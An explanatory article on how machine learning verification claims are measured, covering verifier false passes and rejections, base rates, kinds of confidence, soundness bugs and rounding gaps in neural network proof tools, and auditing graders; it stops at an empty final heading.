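# How verification accuracy and confidence in deployed machine learning systems are measured and justified

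## What verification, accuracy and confidence mean for a machine learning system

Verifying a machine learning system means checking whether it has a property that someone intends to rely on. The property might be that a classifier labels road signs correctly, that vehicle software brakes in time, or that a language model answers tax questions correctly. The verifier is whatever carries out the check and returns a pass or a rejection. It can be a proof tool, a test suite, a human grader, or a second model acting as a judge. The verdict is only as good as the verifier, but people who rely on the system usually see only the verdict.

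Programming benchmarks can reject correct code and accept incomplete code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects, and it counts a model's code change as correct if the change passes a set of tests. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers audited 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. They found material faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In one case the tests imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix without that name failed. The 138 problems were hard cases, not a random sample, so this rate is weak evidence about the other 362. The faulty problems found in the audit make up about 16% of the whole set. OpenAI advised developers to move to SWE-Bench Pro but later withdrew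 the advice. A further audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Some tests were so strict that they rejected working code, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines errors in the lenient direction. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a project) to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, and METR does not treat the result as a limit on what such models can do.

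### The parts of a verification claim

To use the claim that a model "passed verification", a reader needs to know which system was verified, for which property, under what conditions of use, and by whom.

A machine learning system includes the model and the software and procedure used to run it. METR's result concerns particular models run in one piece of controlling software, with a single attempt at each problem. A setup that let a model respond to a reviewer's comments would be a different system. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that the same model can be fit for purpose in one system and unfit in another. Part of the reason is that systems differ in whether they can tolerate an occasional wrong output.

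The property being verified must be defined with equal care. The maintainers refused some code that did what it should but was untidy. Those refusals are evidence against the tests only if the property is "good enough to merge" rather than "fixes the reported bug". Proof tools have the same problem. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. That statement may still not capture the problem somebody had in mind.

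The inputs that matter depend on the conditions in which a system is used. A classifier may do well on ordinary photographs but fail on images that an attacker has altered, and a test on ordinary photographs will not reveal this failure. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a model in an autonomous car, for which robustness to changes in the weather matters more than robustness to changes in image contrast.

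Most verification is done by formal proof, testing, grading or monitoring. A formal proof shows mathematically that a model satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a stated range. Testing runs the model on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with answers fixed in advance. In grading, a person or another model rates each output as acceptable or not. This is often the only option for summaries or advice, where no single expected answer exists. After release, engineers monitor the system's inputs, surroundings, internal state or outputs for departures from what they assumed.

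Some writers reserve "verification" for something close to proof. In their 2017 post *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot use it to mean a compelling argument that a system will not misbehave under a very broad range of circumstances. They contrast it with testing, which can show that at least *n* inputs cause failure, whereas a security guarantee must show that at most *n* do. This objection to testing is strongest when an attacker chooses the inputs. When inputs arise at random from ordinary use, a sample can support an upper limit on the failure rate, though only at a stated level of confidence. Goodfellow and Papernot also judged proof methods for neural networks to be in their infancy. Those methods now have a regular competition, whose sixth edition is described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition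 (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

### The two errors of a verifier

A verifier sorts things into two groups, so it is itself a classifier, and the usual table for classifiers applies to it.

| | In fact correct | In fact incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier passes it** | right pass (rate: sensitivity) | false pass (rate: 1 − specificity) |
| **Verifier rejects it** | false rejection (rate: 1 − sensitivity) | right rejection (rate: specificity) |

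Sensitivity is the probability that the verifier passes a correct item, and specificity is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. Each rate is calculated from a single column of the table, so it describes how the verifier treats items whose true state is already known.

Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much without the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a model grader that marks every answer as correct. Its sensitivity is 1, its specificity is 0, and the system under test scores 100% regardless of its real quality. The opposite failure occurs in practice in *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatically generated checking programs, where many programs reject every test case for their task. These programs have a specificity of 1 but are useless because their sensitivity is 0. In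 one batch of 222 programs, between 68 and 75 rejected everything, depending on the experimental condition, and they accounted for more than 93% of all false rejections.

In practice, some verifiers more often pass wrong answers, while others more often reject correct ones. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based answer checker produced 10.4% false rejections and no false passes on one set of mathematics problems, while a language model in the same role produced 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false passes. Learned graders can also be too strict. Another in the survey wrongly passed only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

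Which error matters more depends on the use. In brake software, a false pass can kill somebody, while a false rejection wastes time and money. In a search for new scientific results, false rejections can matter more, because valid solutions are rare and a person will review whatever the verifier accepts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) therefore first caps false rejections at a low rate, then has the verifier remove as many invalid candidates as it can within that limit.

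Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which items are correct. That knowledge comes from a reference standard, such as expert labels, which can also be wrong. METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. A verifier that agreed perfectly with the historical record would therefore have disagreed with these maintainers on about 32% of the changes.

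### Soundness and completeness

The same table can also describe soundness and completeness, two terms from formal proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a proof method as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. A sound verifier therefore gives no false passes and has a specificity of 1, while a complete verifier gives no false rejections and has a sensitivity of 1. Either property is of little use alone, because a program that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete.

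Papers label the two errors differently. *FAME* (2026) glosses soundness as "no false positives". *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of proof methods, describes a sound tool as one that prevents false *negatives*, because it treats a violation as the thing to detect. A few lines later, the same survey follows the other convention and counts correctly accepted networks as true positives. Both works mean that a sound tool lets nothing faulty through. The terms "false pass" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion.

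*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists a proof tool's possible results as holds, violated and unknown. Unknown results arise largely because exact analysis becomes too slow as a neural network grows, so many tools instead compute a simplified region that contains every output the network could produce. If the whole region is safe, the property holds. If part of it is unsafe, the network may still be safe, but the tool cannot show it. For someone deciding whether to rely on the network, an unknown result has the effect of a rejection. Most recent tools accept unknown results in order to stay sound, meaning that they never report that a property holds when it does not. That guarantee applies to the method on paper, and programming faults or rounding in the deployed network can still produce a false pass.

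### Why the same check means different things in different places

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often good and bad systems pass verification. Someone about to deploy a system that has passed needs to know how often passing systems are bad. That also depends on the base rate, the share of candidates that were defective before verification, which is not a property of the verifier.

Suppose that 10% of candidate systems are defective, and that a check passes 20% of defective candidates and 95% of working ones, so its specificity is 0.80 and its sensitivity is 0.95. Defective candidates that pass make up 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 of the total, and working ones that pass make up 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. In all, 0.875 of candidates pass, and 0.02/0.875, or about 2.3%, of those are defective. Now suppose the same check is used when half the candidates are defective. For 1,000 candidates, the counts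 are as follows.

| | 10% defective at the start | 50% defective at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Defective candidates that pass | 20 | 100 |
| Working candidates that pass | 855 | 475 |
| All candidates that pass | 875 | 575 |
| Defective share of those that pass | 2.3% | 17.4% |

With the same check, a candidate that passes is more than seven times as likely to be defective in the pool with more defects. Rejections, however, are more reliable in that pool, where only 25 of the 425 rejected candidates (about 6%) were fine, compared with 45 of 125 (36%) in the pool with few defects.

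*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to language models that check each other's answers. It defines verifier gain as precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share that was right before any checking. In the worked example, the gain is 7.7 percentage points for the pool with few defects (from 90% to 97.7%) and 32.6 points for the pool with many (from 50% to 82.6%). The check helps more where defects are common, but a larger share of the items it accepts there are still defective.

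The base rate also distorts accuracy, which is the share of a system's outputs, or of a verifier's verdicts, that are correct. The check above is right 93.5% of the time in the pool with few defects and 87.5% of the time in the other. A verifier that passed everything would be right 90% of the time in the pool with few defects. *CLUE* (2025) describes a language model that graded solutions to competition mathematics problems and tended to mark them correct. It caught only 34.4% of a stronger solver's wrong solutions, yet seemed to perform better on that solver's work than on a weaker solver's, because more of the stronger solver's answers were right.

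The example holds the check's two error rates fixed while the pool changes, but in practice they may change too. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that works without reference answers and whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model it checked grew stronger. Lu and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems became more likely to pass wrong answers when the answers were their own or came from a model of the same family. An error rate measured on one system's outputs is therefore weak evidence of how the same verifier will perform on another's.

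### Four things called confidence

Suppose engineers test a road-sign classifier on 200 images and it labels 180 correctly. The file on the classifier may contain four numbers called "confidence", each measuring something different.

The confidence level of an interval describes the procedure that produced it. If 180 of 200 labels are correct, a standard method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 93% for the true accuracy. If people repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value.

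A posterior probability is the probability that a claim is true, given a particular set of results and what was known before. Here the claim is that the true accuracy exceeds 85%, and the results come from these 200 images. The calculation needs a prior, which states how plausible each accuracy was before the test. An engineer whose prior treats all accuracies as equally likely gets about 98%. A colleague who has seen many similar classifiers fall below 85% would get a lower probability.

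A confidence level is easily mistaken for a posterior probability. Suppose a company approves a model when a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its accuracy exceeds the required 90%. This rule approves a model that misses the requirement at most about 5% of the time. If 980 of 1,000 candidates fall just short of 90% and 20 exceed it, the rule might approve 16 of the 20 good models and about 49 of the other 980. About 75% of the approved models would then miss the requirement, although each would be certified with "95% confidence". The 95% is the rule's specificity, which is the share of inadequate models it rejects, rather than the share of approved models that are good.

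*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives a simpler example. A procedure draws two numbers from a continuous population whose average is unknown. If the first is larger, it gives an interval that contains every number; otherwise, it gives an empty one. The interval contains the true average half the time, so the procedure yields a valid 50% confidence interval. But anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether it contains the average, so the 50% doesn't describe their uncertainty. Jerzy Neyman, who devised the theory of confidence intervals, said that the stated percentage is not the probability that a computed interval contains the true value. Yet the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found the opposite belief in every population that researchers had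 studied, including people with long experience.

A model's stated confidence is its estimate of how likely a single answer is to be right. For example, a classifier might label an image "stop sign, 0.98". The model produces this number without measuring it on a test sample, and it can be trusted only if labels marked 0.98 are right about 98% of the time. That agreement is called calibration, and a model can have high accuracy without it.

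An assessor's confidence in an argument is how strongly a careful person should believe its conclusion that the system can be relied on, given all the possible flaws in the evidence and reasoning. An engineer who reads the file has to ask whether the 200 images resemble the roads where the car will drive, whether the people who labelled them made mistakes, and whether accuracy per image is the right property to measure for a car that sees each sign in dozens of frames. She may be 70% sure that the classifier is good enough, even though the 95% interval, the 98% posterior and the 0.98 label in the same file are all correctly computed.

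## Whether a formal proof about a neural network can be trusted

A sound verifier never passes a neural network that lacks the property being checked, so its proofs should in principle need no error rate. In practice, verifiers have bugs, and they analyse an idealised network that differs slightly from the one that runs on a computer.

### How a tool proves a property for every input

The most common property is that small changes to an input do not change its label. A classifier computes a score for each possible label and picks the highest. Take an image x₀ whose correct label is "stop sign", and let the region C contain every image that differs from x₀ by at most a small amount ε in each pixel. For an image x in C, the margin h(x) is the score for "stop sign" minus the highest score for any other label. The verifier has to establish that

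h(x) > 0 for all x in C.

A single input x in C with h(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample and refutes the property. A proof shows that C contains no counterexamples, but it does not cover images outside C. In one benchmark from the annual verification competition, the networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and each proof covers changes to a single image of at most 1/255 of the brightness range.

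The simplest proof method passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers. Consider a network with one input and two neurons:

y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a network computes y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the property is y > 0. The property is true because one of the ReLU terms is always zero and the other equals |x|, so y = 1.5 − |x|, which never falls below 0.5.

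Interval arithmetic bounds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) separately, each between 0 and 1, and subtracts both maximums to get a worse lower bound, 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. The maximums occur at x = 1 and x = −1, so they can't occur together, but the method doesn't account for both terms depending on the same x. The resulting bound is valid but too loose to prove the property.

Splitting the region at x = 0 solves the problem. For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y is at least 0.5. The other half gives the same bound, and the two halves cover every input in the region, so the property holds. A split at x = 0.5 would not be enough, because the lower bound on y over the larger piece would be 0 and the tool would have to split again.

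Branch-and-bound methods automate this procedure. The tool quickly computes a bound for the whole region. If the bound is too loose, the tool splits the problem and bounds each piece, and it continues until it has proved every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time. It can split the range of an input, or split a ReLU neuron into two cases, one for positive inputs and one for negative. In each case the ReLU is a straight line, which is easy to bound. But a network with *n* undecided ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, so the work can grow exponentially.

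Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), the tool that won the 2025 competition, bounds each ReLU with straight lines and keeps those lines as expressions in x. In the example, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. These upper bounds add up to 1, which proves that y is at least 0.5 without any split.

Solver-based methods translate the whole question into equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that records whether it is active. They add the condition h(x) ≤ 0 and search for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that no solution exists, the property holds. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, uses this kind of search and records combinations of neuron states that led to a contradiction so that it does not try them again.

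Formal verification methods for neural networks have become much faster. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Early attempts to verify its properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each property. Networks with more than a few million neurons remain difficult to verify. The fast tools are also complicated programs that combine search strategies, graphics-processor code and commercial solvers, and a mistake in any part can produce a false proof.

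### Why a false proof is hard to notice

A verifier's false passes are much harder to detect than its false rejections. When a verifier reports a violation, it returns a counterexample, and anyone can run the network on that input to see whether the property fails, but it usually returns nothing that another person can run when it reports that a property holds.

Easy test cases help little in checking a verification tool, because other tools can already solve them. On hard cases, often no tool has produced a trustworthy proof and no search has found a counterexample, so nobody knows the right answer. If a new tool then reports a proof, the result doesn't show whether the tool is better than the others or has a bug.

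In the 2023 neural network verification competition, the team behind α,β-CROWN contributed a benchmark of vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from the same type of layer as language models. None of the competing tools found a counterexample in it, and Marabou, a rival tool, reported proofs for 100% of the benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

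The design of the benchmark had made the error hard to see. Its creators removed the instances that a simple bounding method could prove and those in which a standard attack, a search that changes the input step by step to reduce the margin, found a counterexample. On the remaining instances, a program that always answered "holds" would almost never have been contradicted. The benchmark's description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* now includes a warning that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems. For another benchmark, the same team kept a share of instances with known counterexamples, about 18%, to help expose unsound tools.

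### Networks with planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues dealt with the lack of known answers by building networks with counterexamples planted in them. For each network, they generated 20 random inputs with random labels. They chose a point near each of ten inputs, close to the edge of the allowed region, for the network to learn to mislabel. They planted nothing near the other ten so that developers could not assume every property in the benchmark was false.

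The training had two conflicting goals. The first was to make the network give the wrong label at each planted point, but only by a small margin, because a large error is easier for an attack to find. The second was to make the network correct everywhere else. The researchers used adversarial training for this second goal, in which an attack looks for mislabelled inputs and the network learns to label them correctly. Training on only the newest of these inputs tended to undo earlier corrections, so they kept up to 300 recent ones for each original input and trained on all of them.

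The resulting network labels inputs correctly almost everywhere in the region. In one of the networks, the region extended 0.5 from the original input in every direction, and the planted points lay on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly labelled point. To check that the points were well hidden, the researchers ran much stronger attacks, with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and discarded every case in which an attack succeeded. Of 260 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, 206 remained.

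They then ran four verifiers, some of them in two versions, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. All 206 properties are false, so any reported proof is a false pass. The table gives the number of false passes, calculated from the percentages Zhou and colleagues published.

| Tool | Average-pooling networks (20 instances) | Tanh networks (18) | Vision transformers (20) | All other networks (148) |
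|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both relied on auto_LiRPA, a software library that computes bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across its input and averages the numbers inside it, and the library assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. When a network used a different step, the library returned wrong bounds without any warning. Its developers fixed the fault after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

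The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs for 19 of the 20 false properties of vision transformers, so its perfect score on the competition's vision transformers was no evidence that the competition's properties held. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in its connection to Gurobi, a commercial solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

The zeros in the table are weaker evidence of soundness than they may seem. The tools reached no verdict on most of the planted instances, and a tool that runs out of time makes no error. PyRAT gave no false passes, but on the simplest convolutional networks it proved only 25% of the ordinary instances, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN when splitting on neurons. The errors also clustered by layer type, and the 148 instances in the last column use only a few types, so they amount to far fewer than 148 independent tests.

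### Disagreements, smaller failures and checkable proofs

Before SoundnessBench, researchers mainly looked for bugs by comparing tools. If one tool reports that a property holds and another reports a violation, at least one of them is wrong. Running the network on the counterexample shows which. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answer in advance, but it works only when some tool finds a valid counterexample. Agreement between tools is also weak evidence of correctness when they share code. On two of the average-pooling networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have appeared to confirm each other's false proofs.

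When a disagreement between two verifiers reveals a bug, finding its cause is difficult if the network has thousands of neurons. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) describes a tool that shrinks the network while preserving the failure. The tool starts with a faulty verifier, a second verifier that gives the right answer, and a network on which they disagree. It then simplifies the network step by step, for example by replacing ReLUs with linear functions and merging layers, or by merging two neurons into one. After each step it reruns both verifiers and keeps the change only if the failure persists.

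Elsaleh and Katz used DelBugV to simplify the networks behind 13 disagreements between verifiers in the 2021 competition. The networks shrank by 96.8% on average, and one went from 1,306 neurons to 11, few enough for a developer to work through by hand. However, a simplification could make the faulty verifier right and the other one wrong, and DelBugV would then preserve a different bug. Elsaleh and Katz consider this unlikely because each step changes little, and they suggest using several reference verifiers that must all agree. DelBugV can also work without a second verifier, but only if the faulty one returns invalid counterexamples. Investigating a false proof requires another tool that disagrees, so DelBugV can't find false proofs that no other tool contradicts.

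Proof-producing verifiers address that problem by supplying, with each verdict, a proof that a separate program can check. In the two-neuron example, the proof could consist of the split at x = 0 and the bound of 0.5 on each half. The checker would only need to confirm that the halves cover the region and that the arithmetic is right, however the verifier found the split. A bug in the search could waste time or lead to a proof that fails the check, but it could not produce an accepted false proof unless the checker was also wrong. Zhou and colleagues point out that each such system is tied to a particular verifier and can't test the many tools that produce no proofs. For those tools, planted counterexamples can reveal a bug but cannot confirm an individual verdict.

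### How the 2025 competition treated wrong answers

The 2025 competition awarded 10 points for a correct verdict, 0 for "unknown", and −150 for an incorrect verdict. When tools disagreed, the tool that reported a violation had to supply a counterexample. The organisers ran the network on that input and accepted the violation only if the property failed. They ignored the outputs the tools listed, because some were missing and others differed from what the organisers' software computed.

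The penalty discourages guessing but does not rule it out. A wrong guess loses 150 points, as many as fifteen correct guesses earn, so a tool that guessed "holds" would gain points on average if it was right more than 15 times in 16 (93.75%). In practice the threshold may be lower, because on a benchmark without known answers, a wrong "holds" is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool can therefore score highly while producing false proofs at a rate that would be unacceptable in an aircraft.

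Two benchmarks in the main track had known answers. One was a version of SoundnessBench in which every property is false. It uses only fully connected, convolutional and ReLU layers. Zhou and colleagues had found no false proofs in such networks, so this version does not test the layers where they had found bugs. The original benchmark also included ordinary instances to conceal which properties were false, but the competition's published description states that every property in this version is false.

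The other benchmark, SAT ReLU, consists of networks built from 100 random logic formulas, half of which have a solution. Each network is built so that a counterexample exists exactly when its formula has a solution. Half of the properties are therefore true, so the benchmark can reveal false rejections as well as false passes.

Some tools in the competition could return a "holds" verdict without proving the property. SobolBox, which finished last of the seven ranked tools, samples many inputs and looks for violations near the most extreme outputs. If it finds none, it can report that the property holds, although its developer describes such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV, which finished fifth, includes one method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. A user therefore has to find out which method produced a verdict before relying on it. *The 7th International Verification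 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the following year's event, which again compared the tools on standard hardware.

### The network on paper and the network that runs

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves a property of a network that computes with exact real numbers. A computer stores numbers with limited digits and rounds after most operations, so the deployed network's outputs can differ slightly from those of the network in the proof.

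The size of the difference depends on the precision of the numbers. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, stores 24 binary digits. The number 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴, and the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0. Double precision stores 53 binary digits and gives the correct answer, 1. The result also depends on the order of operations. In single precision, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1, because the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the small one. A network adds up thousands of numbers, and the order can change with the processor, the software library or the number of inputs handled at once. On parallel hardware, the order may vary from run to run.

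Rounding can break a property that is provable for real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, which divides x by 1 + |x| and often replaces sigmoid (S-shaped) functions that take more computation. With real numbers, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. The computer rounds up when it adds 1 to the second input, which makes the denominator slightly too large and the result slightly too small.

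Carefully built verifiers account for their own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that this is not enough, because users rely on the output of the deployed program. Szász and his co-authors call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output of the formula, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce.

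"No Soundness in the Real World" proves that theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds hold for exact arithmetic, does not guarantee practical soundness, where they hold for the deployed program's output, even for a network that only adds numbers. For example, a verifier working in double precision can correctly conclude that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, while a program in single precision returns 0. The same failure can occur at equal precision if the program adds in a different order from the verifier. In the paper's experiments, every verifier tested on networks built to exploit such differences missed the harmful behaviour in at least some of them.

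The researchers designed those networks to deceive verifiers, so the results show what an attacker could achieve, not how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. Manino and colleagues translated ordinary networks from the verification competition into C, a programming language common in small devices, and tested whether the known counterexamples still worked. The counterexamples worked for 206 of 208 violated properties, which suggests that violations usually survive the translation. The same test can't be run on properties that hold, because they have no counterexamples.

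An engineer can sometimes make a proof apply to the deployed program by restricting how the program runs. If it always performs its operations in one known order, a verifier that uses the same order, precision and rounding rules can give bounds that hold for the program. If rounding can change the margin by at most δ, a proof that the real-number margin is always greater than δ also covers the program.

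Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/1,024. Adding such numbers is exact as long as the total fits in the available space, so the order of additions no longer matters. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error has a known limit. *No Soundness in the Real World* mentions this as a route to practically sound verification but does not present such a verifier. The engineer has to convert the network to the coarser numbers first, and the proof must cover the converted version.

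### Verifying the program itself

Engineers could also verify the code instead of the formula. General software verifiers can reason about C programs, including how they round numbers. To test how well this works for neural networks, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 short programs that range from single mathematical functions to whole networks. For most of the programs, they established in advance whether the stated property holds, either by construction or by trying every possible 32-bit input. The property holds for about half of all the programs.

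Eight verifiers, in versions from 2024, ran for up to 900 seconds on each program. On average, 11% of the verdicts were correct, 3% were incorrect and the rest were inconclusive. Of the 1,018 definite verdicts, 225 (about 22%) were wrong. Nearly all of these errors were false rejections, in which a tool reported a fault that did not exist. Only 10 of the 265 "safe" verdicts were wrong, so a "safe" verdict was much more reliable than an "unsafe" one. All 10 came from one tool, PeSCo, which gave 34 "safe" verdicts in total, and all were on networks that encode logic formulas.

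Many of the false rejections involved functions such as the exponential, whose exact rounding can vary between software libraries. When the researchers supplied explicit code for these functions, the tools CBMC and Pinaka made far fewer errors. CPAChecker and PeSCo gave more definite verdicts than before, but most of the verdicts were wrong.

The verifiers also did worse on larger networks, solving on average 42% of the problems about single layers but only 3% of those about control networks with a few hundred neurons. By contrast, tools that reason about the real-number formula can handle some networks with more than a million neurons. For now, an engineer with a large network can get a proof about the formula but usually not about the code.

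The reliability of the verifier ESBMC, which Manino and his co-authors all help develop, has changed quickly between versions. The 2023 version gave 295 wrong verdicts on the benchmark, many of them because of an error in an unrelated part of the program that went unnoticed until the first edition of NeuroCodeBench appeared. The 2024 version gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. The 2025 version gave 231 correct verdicts but 10 wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave no wrong verdicts but solved only 114 problems. A result with no wrong verdicts for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, and developers need to repeat tests with known answers after every substantial change.

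## How the error rate of a grader or test suite is established

Human graders, model judges and test suites come with no mathematical guarantee, so people have to measure how often they are wrong, usually through an audit. Auditors take items that the verifier has judged, use a more reliable source to find out which are correct, and count the verifier's mistakes.

### Designing the audit

The auditors first write down what counts as correct, including how to treat borderline cases, and then choose a reference standard, usually expert judgement. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used specialist referees to assess 39 proofs that four AI systems had written for ten unpublished research problems. Two or three specialists refereed each proof without knowing which system had produced it. The organisers used their reports to give each proof one of four grades: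 essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The top two grades counted as a pass. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that some proofs were on the edge of "minor revisions", which left the final scores slightly uncertain. More referees might not have settled those cases, because the doubt was partly about where to draw the line between grades.

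The audit sample must contain enough incorrect items to measure specificity. If 95% of a system's answers are right, a random sample of 200 contains only about 10 wrong ones. If the verifier rejects 8 of those, its estimated specificity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 94%. If it rejects 80 of 100 wrong answers, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten correct and ten incorrect items, then using the rough error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two groups.

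Auditors can look for incorrect items where they are likely to be, such as among the verifier's rejections. Suppose a model judge passes 9,200 of 10,000 answers and rejects the other 800, and experts label 200 answers from each group.

| | Judge passed | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the full set | 9,200 | 800 |
| Answers the experts labelled | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, correct | 196 | 100 |
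| Of these, incorrect | 4 | 100 |
| Answers that each labelled one represents | 46 | 4 |

These labels need to be weighted before the rates are calculated, because each labelled pass represents 46 answers and each labelled rejection only 4. The sample contains 104 incorrect answers, of which the judge rejected 100 and passed 4. The full set therefore contains about 4 × 46 = 184 false passes and 100 × 4 = 400 correct rejections, which gives a specificity of 400/584, or 68%. Without weighting, it would appear to be 96%. Weighting raises sensitivity from 66% to 96%. The corrected specificity depends heavily on the four labelled false passes. If the experts had found six, it would have been 59%.

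Guerriero's 2022 thesis, *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-Based Image Classifiers*, describes DeepEST, a sampling method designed to find as many misclassified images as possible while still giving an unbiased estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

The people who label the sample should not see the verifier's verdicts or depend on its output in any other way. Ravikumar (2026) ran into both problems in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* Ravikumar asked language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and measured how often they named something not in the catalogue. A matching program decided whether each recommendation referred to a real entry. In an early round of labelling, the annotator chose from possible matches retrieved by the program under test. When the program missed an entry, the annotator never saw it either, so the program's sensitivity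 was measured at exactly 100% on the catalogue where it made the most mistakes. Ravikumar discarded those labels.

In the next round, the labelling form displayed the verdict of the model judge that Ravikumar later adopted. To test whether this had influenced the annotator, Ravikumar had 59 titles labelled again with the verdict hidden, and about 95% of the labels stayed the same. But the new form also listed some different candidates, and the check had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. Hiding the verdict from the start is much easier than ruling out its influence afterwards.

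### Why agreement misleads

The simplest way to report an audit is to give the share of items on which the verifier and the reference standard agree. This share gives very little information when most items are correct. In this example, a grader with 96% sensitivity and 80% specificity has marked 1,000 answers, 950 of them correct.

| | In fact correct | In fact incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
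| Grader passes | 912 | 10 | 922 |
| Grader rejects | 38 | 40 | 78 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The grader agrees with the reference standard on 952 answers, or 95.2%. A grader that passed everything without reading it would agree on 95.0%.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the grader handed out the same number of passes and rejections at random. Here pₑ = 0.922 × 0.95 + 0.078 × 0.05 = 0.880, so κ = (0.952 − 0.880)/(1 − 0.880) = 0.60. The grader that passes everything has pₒ = pₑ = 0.95, which gives a kappa of 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

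Kappa identifies the useless grader, but it also depends on how common incorrect answers are. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the grader in the table would have a kappa of 0.76 if half the answers were wrong, but only 0.27 if 1% were. A rule such as "accept any grader with a kappa above 0.6" would therefore accept the grader in the first case and reject it in the second. Auditors can avoid this problem by reporting both sensitivity and specificity, each with its interval. In the table, the interval is 95% to 97% for sensitivity and 67% to 89% for specificity, which was estimated from only 50 answers.

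### When the reference standard is wrong

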